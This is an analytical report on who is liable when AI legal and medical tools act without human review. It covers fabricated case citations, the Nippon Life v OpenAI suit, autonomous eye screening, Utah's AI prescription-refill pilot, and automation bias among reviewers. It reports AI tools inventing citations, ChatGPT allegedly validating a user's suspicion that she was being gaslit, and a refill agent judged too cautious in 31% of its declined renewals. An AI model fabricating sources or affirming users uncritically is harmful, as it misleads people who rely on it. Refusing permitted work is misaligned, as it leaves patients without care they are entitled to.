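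A federal court ordered Arleesha Wilson, an Ohio lawyer, to pay $7,500 for citing four nonexistent cases. A couple also won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute that had nothing to do with AI. She had paid none of the penalties by the time of her disciplinary hearing. In November 2026 the state's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

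Fake citations can embarrass a lawyer without giving the client a malpractice claim. On the day he imposed the fine, the judge also dismissed Mata's lawsuit because it was filed too late, so real citations would probably not have saved it. The clients in *Couvrette* have a stronger basis for a malpractice claim, since the lawyers' conduct led the court to throw out their claims. But they would still have to show that those claims were worth something.

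Under English law, failing to check may also be negligent. According to *AI liability clarified?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement lists failing to look for hallucinations (false or invented output) and choosing an unsuitable model as ways a professional can be negligent.

### How many courts have found invented citations?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who tracks AI hallucinations in legal filings, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He normally counts a case if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, but he also includes some in which AI use was only alleged.

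The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. When Vaquill downloaded the data in October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Charlotin had marked 116 of those 587 as leading to a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' cases that listed a monetary amount, the median was $3,000. The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors courts missed.

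Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He credits better AI models for most of the decline and does not think the total is very large. He may well be right, although some of the decline could reflect decisions he has not yet found. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. A judge can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to learn that a brief misdescribes it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's mistakes, and a search for fake citations would not catch those.

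Britain has fewer known cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). One concerned a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling.

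### How often are legal AI tools wrong?

The best-known measurement of how often AI legal research tools hallucinate comes from Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). In 2024 they asked about 200 legal questions of tools that search a legal database before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The rate was about 17% for tools from LexisNexis and Practical Law and 33% for Westlaw's, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites these results, but companies have since replaced the models behind the products.

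In a later test, published in October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI put about 200 research questions to three legal AI tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without AI. The AI tools were about 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%. In a separate 2025 study of contract drafting, the group LegalBenchmarks found that lawyers produced a reliable first draft in about 57% of tasks and the best AI tool did so in 73%.

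A firm accused of negligence could use these comparisons to show that relying on AI for a first draft was reasonable. They are much weaker evidence that nobody needed to read the draft, since a tool that was right 73% of the time produced unreliable drafts the other 27%.

Small error rates also add up over a long document. If a tool gets 1% of citations wrong and the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). At a 17% error rate, the chance is about 98%.

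### Documents that no judge reads

Opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes in court filings, but most contracts, wills and company filings get no such scrutiny, and an error may stay hidden until somebody needs the document years later. Charlotin's database would record these errors only if they reached a court and the judge discussed AI.

A human mistake in a General Motors filing shows how expensive an unnoticed error can be. In 2008 the company was repaying about $300 million of financing, and its law firm prepared forms to remove the lenders' claims on its property from a public register. The firm mistakenly included the form for a separate $1.5 billion loan. Lawyers on both sides saw the drafts and missed the error, and nobody noticed it until after GM went bankrupt in 2009. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the filing was effective because JPMorgan, which acted for the lenders,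 had authorised the document, even though it had never meant to give up security for the larger loan. Some of the lenders then sued GM's law firm and lost, because the firm represented GM and owed them no duty.

An AI agent with access to the register could make the same filing without anyone seeing a draft. The GM decision suggests that a lender would be bound by a filing it approved, and that its best claim would be against its own lawyers.

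A mistake in a will often comes to light only after the person who could explain it has died. The estate may have lost nothing, because the money has gone to the wrong relative. In *White v Jones* (1995), the House of Lords let two daughters recover £9,000 each from solicitors who had delayed preparing their father's new will. Most American states also let intended beneficiaries sue the lawyer, though New York and Texas generally do not. These decisions depend on what a lawyer agreed to do for a client, so they would be hard to extend to a software company whose terms deny that it gives legal advice.

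### The missing renewal clause

A baker rents a shop for $60,000 a year. Her landlord agrees by email to a five-year lease, with an option to renew for another five years at the same rent. Her law firm's AI agent drafts the lease, leaves out the option and sends it for signature before any lawyer has read it. When the lease ends, the landlord demands $76,000 a year. She stays and pays $80,000 more over the next five years than she would have under the option.

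She can easily prove that the law firm owed her a duty of care, because she was its client. She can probably prove carelessness too, since a competent lawyer would have compared the lease with the agreed terms. She does not have to explain why the AI agent dropped the clause. She must also prove that the landlord would have signed a lease containing the option and that she would have used it. The emails are good evidence of the first point, and her decision to stay at a higher rent supports the second.

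Her claim would be harder if she had wanted the option but the firm had never raised it with the landlord. An American court would generally ask whether the landlord would more likely than not have agreed. If the chance of agreement was 40%, she would get nothing. An English court can award damages for the lost chance, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995). She could then recover 40% of the loss, or $32,000.

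The firm could argue that she should have read the lease herself or asked a court to correct it to match the emails. It might also argue that she sued too late. In New York she normally has three years from the lawyer's mistake to sue, even if she did not know about it, so her claim could expire two years before the renewal date. In England she has six years from signing to sue for breach of contract. She can also sue there for negligence up to three years after she discovers the problem, but no later than 15 years after the careless act.

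She has much less recourse against the company that supplied the AI agent to the firm, because she has no contract with it and the economic loss rule will usually defeat a negligence claim. The firm could claim under its own contract with the supplier, subject to any liability cap.

If she had used the software without a lawyer, she would have a contract with the supplier. She would have to prove that the supplier had promised a lease matching her instructions, but standard disclaimers usually deny any such promise. Even if she succeeded, a liability cap could limit her damages to a few hundred dollars. She might do better with a claim for misleading advertising if the supplier had told her that its documents were as good as a lawyer's and she had relied on that.

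She could also argue that the company had acted as her lawyer. In *Bowers v Transamerica* (1983), a company that was not a law firm had prepared the legal documents for a property sale, and Washington's Supreme Court held it to a lawyer's standard of care. If a court extended that reasoning to software, she could recover on much the same basis as a law firm's client. The supplier would answer that she had drafted the lease herself, using its software as a tool.

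### Can software practise law without a licence?

American states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, which usually means applying the law to another person's particular situation without a licence. People may represent themselves, and publishers may sell books and blank forms. Software falls between a form and an adviser. In 1999 a federal court banned the program *Quicken Family Lawyer* in Texas. The state legislature responded by permitting such products if they carry a clear notice that they are not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then lifted the ban.

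England restricts less legal work. Only authorised people can conduct litigation or carry out certain other "reserved" tasks, but anyone may write a will or give general legal advice for money. A customer of an unregulated will-writing service therefore cannot complain that it had no licence, and usually cannot go to the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about regulated lawyers.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, instead challenged the advertising of DoNotPay, a company that promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to check its quality. Under an order that became final in 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming to perform like a lawyer unless it had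 evidence. A case about advertising offers little help against a company that makes modest claims but drafts a bad lease. An Illinois law firm had also sued DoNotPay for practising without a licence, but a judge dismissed that case in 2023 because the firm could not show that it had been harmed.

*Nippon Life v OpenAI* is more directly about whether a chatbot can practise law. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. She allegedly gave the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslit, and it replied that she was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to pursue the case herself. She filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight other documents in the old case and then started a new one, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

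The insurer is suing OpenAI in Chicago for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It alleges that OpenAI practised law without a licence, interfered with the settlement and helped Dela Torre abuse the court process. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The case was still pending on 9 October, when Kalish (2026) analysed it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

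OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT only predicts text, so it cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, not the software, and that the way OpenAI trained the model shows its intent. The second argument seems weak, since OpenAI could train a model to help people with legal questions without intending to break one particular settlement. The licensing claim does not depend on intent, but Kalish points out that Nippon relied on a statute for unlicensed individuals and did not plead the 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from practising law.

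Nippon was also the opponent of Dela Torre, who took the advice. If Nippon wins, the money will cover its own costs as an insurer, not the losses of a layperson whom a chatbot misled. Someone in Dela Torre's position might have a more natural claim, because licensing laws exist largely to protect clients. The Illinois Supreme Court explained in 1841 that they guard a client against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". But that user would have accepted OpenAI's terms, and would have to prove that she gave up something of value. An insurance claim she had already settled may have been worth nothing.

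### AI legal services with a licence

A regulator can instead license a service that relies on AI and make named people responsible for it. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield AI, an English law firm that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software reads the invoice, writes reminders and prepares court claims. The software takes no step without the client's approval and does not propose case law, which removes the main source of invented citations. The firm's solicitors remain accountable for everything the software produces. Philip Young, a co-founder, planned to check every output at first and samples later.

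Once the firm checks only samples, some documents will go out without a lawyer reading them. Clients will have approved them, but a shop owner, for example, may not notice that her claim names the wrong company. If the error stops her recovering the debt, she can sue the regulated firm for negligence or complain to the Legal Ombudsman without having to prove that software can practise law.

American programmes vary by state. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a "sandbox" in which it can waive the usual restrictions for companies that submit to monitoring. Its high-risk categories have included software that works without a lawyer. Companies report complaints, and the regulator looks for customers who got the wrong legal result, failed to use a right they had or bought a service they did not need. Since 2021, Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms if each firm has a compliance lawyer.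 An AI company can therefore own a firm there, but the firm's lawyers keep their ordinary duties to check and supervise.

England and the United States differ more on insurance than on supervision. An English law firm that operates as a company, as Garfield does, must carry at least £3 million of cover for each claim, which would easily pay for the baker's lost option. Only two American states, Oregon and Idaho, generally require lawyers in private practice to have malpractice insurance. In the other states, a client can win a suit against an uninsured lawyer and still collect nothing if the lawyer has no money.

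## Who is liable when no clinician reviews a diagnosis or a prescription?

A doctor who makes the final decision about a patient is usually liable for it, even if software advised her. If the AI's output takes effect without a clinician's review, an injured patient has to claim against the AI's supplier or the clinic or hospital that chose to use it. The economic loss rule does not block these claims, because the patient has a physical injury, but it is difficult to prove that anyone was at fault.

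### When a doctor takes the AI's advice

A medical malpractice claim is an ordinary negligence claim against a health professional. Suppose software suggests that a man's chest pain is indigestion. His doctor agrees and sends him home, where he has a heart attack. A court would ask whether a competent doctor would have sent him home. The software's suggestion is evidence on that question, but it does not excuse the doctor.

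The doctor's involvement also protects the software company. Most American states have a "learned intermediary" rule for drugs and many medical devices that lets a maker meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A developer that sells a system for use without a doctor would probably have to warn patients directly.

Hospitals are vicariously liable for the doctors they employ, but many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, so patients often sue the hospital for its own negligence too. In *Thompson v Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital must provide adequate equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee the care they give and adopt proper policies. A patient could argue that a hospital broke these duties by buying a diagnostic system that nobody had tested on patients like her, or by giving staff no way to question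 its results.

In England, a hospital's non-delegable duty may still protect patients if software replaces an employed radiologist. Patients could also rely on *Darnley v Croydon* (2018), in which a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital owed him a duty not to give misleading information, even through staff with no medical training. A hospital would find it hard to argue that it owes a lesser duty to patients who ask its AI agent how urgent their symptoms are.

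### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the results, according to Healio's *FDA allows marketing of IDx-DR artificial intelligence device for diabetic retinopathy detection* (2018). Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes. The software then outputs either a referral to an eye professional or an instruction to screen again in 12 months.

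The FDA relied on a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of their eyes, which graders at a specialist centre in Wisconsin used to decide who had the disease. They found more than mild disease in 198 people, or 23.8%. The software detected 87.2% of those cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease (its specificity).

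If 10,000 patients took the test and 23.8% had the disease, 2,380 would need a referral. The software would miss about 305 of them (12.8%), who would get instructions to come back in a year. It would also refer about 709 people who did not have the disease. The trial was fairly small, so the true number of missed cases could plausibly be between about 210 and 430. If only 10% of the patients had the disease, the software would miss about 128.

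One wrong result would not blind most of the 305, because the disease often progresses slowly and the next test may catch it. A patient who did lose her sight would have to prove that an earlier referral would probably have saved it. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a cancer patient whose chance of long-term survival had fallen from 42% to 25% after a doctor's mistake, because he would probably not have survived anyway. Massachusetts and many other American states do award damages for a lost chance in medical cases.

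She would also have to prove fault or a defect. A missed case does not obviously make a test defective if the test detects 87.2% of cases, as its maker says it does.

The developer of IDx-DR has accepted more liability than the law clearly requires. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the company assumes contractual liability in place of clinicians, and calls the arrangement exceptional. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, wants such arrangements to be normal. Under a policy it adopted in 2019, developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, carry suitable insurance and put this in their agreements with users. The AMA's members would benefit from this policy, but the AMA's reasoning is sound when the doctor has no chance to check the result.

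A developer's promise to the clinic does not necessarily give the patient a claim of her own. She may have to sue the clinic, which would then ask the developer to pay. The clinic may also lose its protection if it uses the device on patients who should not take the test. These include people who are pregnant, have persistent blurred vision or have had laser treatment in the eye, according to Review of Optometry's *Artificial Intelligence Takes On Diabetic Retinopathy*. If a clinic screened a pregnant woman and the software missed her disease, the developer could reasonably refuse to pay.

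Other companies now sell similar systems. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of one of them, with over 1,200 patients. The AMA's policy does not bind these companies, so a clinic needs to check what each contract offers.

### Which medical software does the FDA regulate?

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and must advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. The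 eye test fails the first condition because it analyses images, and no professional reviews its reasoning.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The FDA's commissioner said the change would promote innovation in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Eased enforcement may let more software reach doctors without FDA review, which makes the doctor's own check more important.

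Software that advises patients directly is generally still a device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance. But the definition depends on what the developer intends the software to do. The developer of a general chatbot can say the chatbot isn't intended for diagnosis, even if many people use it for that.

### Can FDA approval block a patient's claim?

Federal law stops states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from the FDA's, which can override (pre-empt) a patient's state-law claim. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure after the doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred claims that the catheter's design and label were unsafe, because the FDA had approved both through premarket approval, its most demanding process. Patients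 can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's requirements.

Most devices reach the market through an easier process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared this way.

IDx-DR went through a third process, De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA sets specific conditions for each kind, so the developer could argue that its case is like *Riegel*. A patient could answer that the review was less demanding than premarket approval. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

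Pre-emption matters more when there is no doctor. Riegel could have sued the doctor who overinflated the catheter. A patient who gets a wrong result from an autonomous test might have only the clinic left to sue, and the clinic could argue that it used an authorised device exactly as the FDA intended. A developer's contractual promise to pay would probably survive pre-emption, because the developer made it voluntarily. *Riegel* does not protect developers whose software avoids FDA regulation.

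### Utah lets an AI agent renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI agent from Doctronic would become the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. The state's AI office can temporarily waive regulations for companies testing new products. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

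The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The 192 permitted drugs include statins, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI agent checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent health changes. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

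Doctors check fewer of the renewals as the pilot progresses, which also changes whom an injured patient would sue.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor checks | Whom the patient would mainly sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | The doctor who approved it, and Doctronic |
| Two | Next 1,000 | After the AI agent has issued it | Doctronic, and the doctor if she could still have prevented the harm |
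| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctronic |

Under the agreement, patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have, including claims for damages. But Utah's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely because her name is on a renewal that the AI agent issued.

The agreement requires Doctronic to have sufficient "financial resources" but does not require insurance. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. The agreement would not stop the company from reducing or dropping that cover.

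In its own terms of service, however, Doctronic said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists updates to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's changes.

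The waiver might have failed in court anyway. In *Tunkl v Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from negligence that a hospital made a patient sign before admission, and many other states follow similar reasoning. Even so, a patient who read that he could recover at most $200 might never have called a lawyer.

### A renewal that causes a bleed

Suppose the AI agent renews apixaban, a blood thinner on the permitted list, for a man who has started taking ibuprofen every day. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding, and he has a serious stomach bleed. In phase one, he would have an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor who approved the renewal. In phase three, he would have to show that Doctronic had been careless, for example because the agent never asked about painkillers. If the agent asked and he said he took none, Doctronic would have a good defence.

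Doctronic could also argue that its process was no worse than ordinary medical practice, and the state's memorandum would support that argument. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue after a brief look, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based only on the dispensing history. But the memorandum also warns that incomplete records matter most for chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

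The AI office proposed that Doctronic ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding and new painkillers before every refill, and refer them to a doctor if they answer yes. It also proposed removing heart rhythm drugs such as flecainide from the list. A patient's lawyer could use these proposals to show that Doctronic knew about the danger and had an easy way to reduce it.

### What the pilot has found so far

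The results from the first five months look fairly good. The AI agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors thought the agent was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

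At those rates, both doctors would withhold approval from 30 of every 1,000 renewals that the AI agent recommended. In phase three, a 10% sample would include about three of the 30, and the doctor would see them only after the pharmacy had the prescription. Not all 30 would be dangerous, since the doctors may just have wanted more information.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use on its own. The College is right, because a rare but fatal mistake would barely change the rate.

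After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers did find possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so these results are weak evidence of how the system would perform without a doctor's approval.

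The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports. Doctronic considers its AI agent part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether it had sought the FDA's permission.

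### Other pilots, in Utah and elsewhere

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah's pilots also included Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's can issue a first prescription, for acne. Two doctors must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. Later, a doctor reviews only a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or an escalation. To move between stages, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

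ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona.

Europe has moved faster on automated image reading than on automated prescribing. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. If such software missed a tumour, the patient could claim under the EU's new product liability rules, provided they cover the version that read the scan.

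### When the patient asks a chatbot

Many people describe their symptoms to a general chatbot and act on the answer without contacting a clinic. They have no doctor or hospital to sue, so they have to claim against the developer. The Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's advice for delaying his treatment for a pulmonary embolism is in this position.

Developers can rely on *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. A chatbot developer would argue that the chatbot's answers are also just information.

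But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot that asks a man about his age, leg pain and breathing, and then tells him to rest at home, is closer to examining a patient than to publishing a book. The comparison with a book is more convincing when a user asks what a pulmonary embolism is.

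Even if *Winter* does not defeat the pastor's claim, he must prove that he would otherwise have gone to hospital in time, and that earlier treatment would have prevented some of the harm. OpenAI could argue that he ignored warnings to see a doctor, if the chatbot gave any, and that his damages should be reduced because he was partly at fault. The full conversation would therefore be the most important evidence.

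A developer also weakens its claim that its chatbot is not a medical device if it advertises the chatbot for interpreting symptoms or test results. A disclaimer deep in the terms of service would do little to offset the advertising.

### Should the company that removes the clinician take on her liability?

There is a strong case for holding the company that provides the AI liable when no clinician reviews its decisions. The company decides which questions the AI asks and when it calls a doctor, holds the records, and can buy insurance. It also saves the cost of the clinician's time. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal and $39 for a video visit with a doctor. Patients should not lose the right to compensation because a company found a cheaper way to provide the same service.

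The main objection is that this would discourage tools that are better than the care people actually get. Suppose half of the 10,000 diabetic patients would never have seen an eye doctor. Even if eye doctors caught every case they saw, 1,190 people with the disease would go undetected, while the software would miss 305. Yet only the people missed by the software would have anyone to sue.

If 1% of the 305 patients each received $300,000, compensation would add about $90 to the price of every test, and some clinics might then stop offering the test. The same concern applies to renewals, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and may otherwise go without their medicine.

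This objection is much stronger against making developers pay for every missed case than against giving them a doctor's liability. A doctor is liable only for wrong diagnoses that a competent colleague would have avoided. If courts applied the same test to software, the developer would not pay for subtle cases that a good eye doctor would also have missed, but it would pay for obvious ones, even if the software's average accuracy was excellent. That seems a reasonable condition for selling a diagnosis without a clinician, and it gives the developer a reason to fix those errors.

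Holding the company liable helps patients only if it can pay. A man left with $2 million of care costs after a brain haemorrhage gains little from a good claim against a start-up with no money, so Utah should make malpractice insurance a condition of these pilots.

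## When is it negligent to leave out human review, and does adding it help?

Leaving out human review is negligent if the review would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. But reviewers often approve an AI agent's mistakes, so a business can pay for review that protects few customers and leaves an employee to take the blame.

### The Hand formula

The usual way to make this comparison comes from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge with nobody on board. In January 1944 a tug's crew moved mooring lines in New York harbour. The barge *Anna C* broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who looked after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours.

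Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of precautions (B). An owner who skips precautions is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand thought it fair to expect the owner to have someone on board during working hours, which reduced what the owner could recover for the sinking.

Courts seldom decide negligence by multiplying actual numbers. American judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, and English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), for example, the House of Lords found a cricket club not liable after a ball struck a woman in the road, because balls had been hit out of the ground only about six times in 30 years.

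### A booking service with a $2 check

Suppose a booking service's AI agent makes 10,000 bookings and gets 1% of them wrong. Each error costs a customer $400, so customers lose $40,000. An employee could check each booking for $2 and would catch 70% of the errors. The checks would cost $20,000 and prevent $28,000 of losses, so it is careless to leave out the checks.

If a better model halves the error rate to 0.5%, the same checks prevent only $1.40 of loss per booking. The service is then not negligent if it skips them, but 50 customers still lose $400 each and cannot recover that money by arguing that the service should have reviewed their bookings. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents.

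At a 1% error rate, a check that catches 70% of errors prevents an average of 0.7% of the possible loss. If the check costs $2, it is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $286 ($2 ÷ 0.007). This supports letting the AI agent handle bookings where the possible loss is small and asking a person to approve the rest, whatever the price. A $300 non-refundable ticket needs a check, while a $1,000 hotel room with free cancellation may not.

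Delay also adds to the cost. If fares rise by an average of $1 while bookings wait for an employee, the check costs $3 in total and no longer pays for itself at a 1% error rate.

A customer who has lost only money would normally make this argument in a contract claim, because the economic loss rule limits negligence claims. English law, for example, implies a promise of reasonable care into consumer contracts for services.

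### What the formula leaves out

The formula works best when money can fully repair the harm. Suppose checking each prescription costs $2 and prevents one death per million prescriptions. The check is worthwhile if a court values a life at $10 million, but not at $1 million, so the answer depends on a number that many people would refuse to choose. Juries may also punish a company for making the calculation. In *Grimshaw v Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after evidence that Ford had rejected cheap improvements to the Pinto's fuel system to save money.

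An average error rate can also hide errors that affect every user at once. Suppose one software update in 100 makes the AI agent misread every date, and the service makes 10,000 bookings after each update. The average error rate is still 1%, but the faulty update causes $4 million in losses at once, which could bankrupt the service before it compensates anyone.

However, these errors are much cheaper to catch. If a reviewer notices 70% of wrong dates, checking five bookings after each update would reveal the problem about 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵), assuming the checks are independent. That costs $10 instead of $20,000, as long as the service holds the other bookings until the reviewer has finished. Skipping such a cheap check would be hard to defend.

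The formula also does not account for who agreed to take the risk. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a patient who does not know that a hospital is using AI. A traveller can reasonably choose an unreviewed booking that costs $2 less if the service tells her how often its AI agent makes mistakes, but a patient who does not know about the AI cannot choose whether to accept its risk.

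### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and experiments suggest it is often too optimistic. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI system was simulated and made far more errors than a hospital should accept, so these figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

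Training doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The lower average includes the three cases with correct advice, so the errors probably reduced scores on the other three by more than the overall gap of 11.6 points.

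Better design can make human review more effective. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in half of the cases. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors without these cues, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

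How easily a reviewer can check the answer also matters. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and its explanations do not reliably help. An employee can compare a flight date with the customer's message in seconds, so 70% may be realistic for that error. It is less realistic for a complicated scan or investment strategy.

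### When users approve everything

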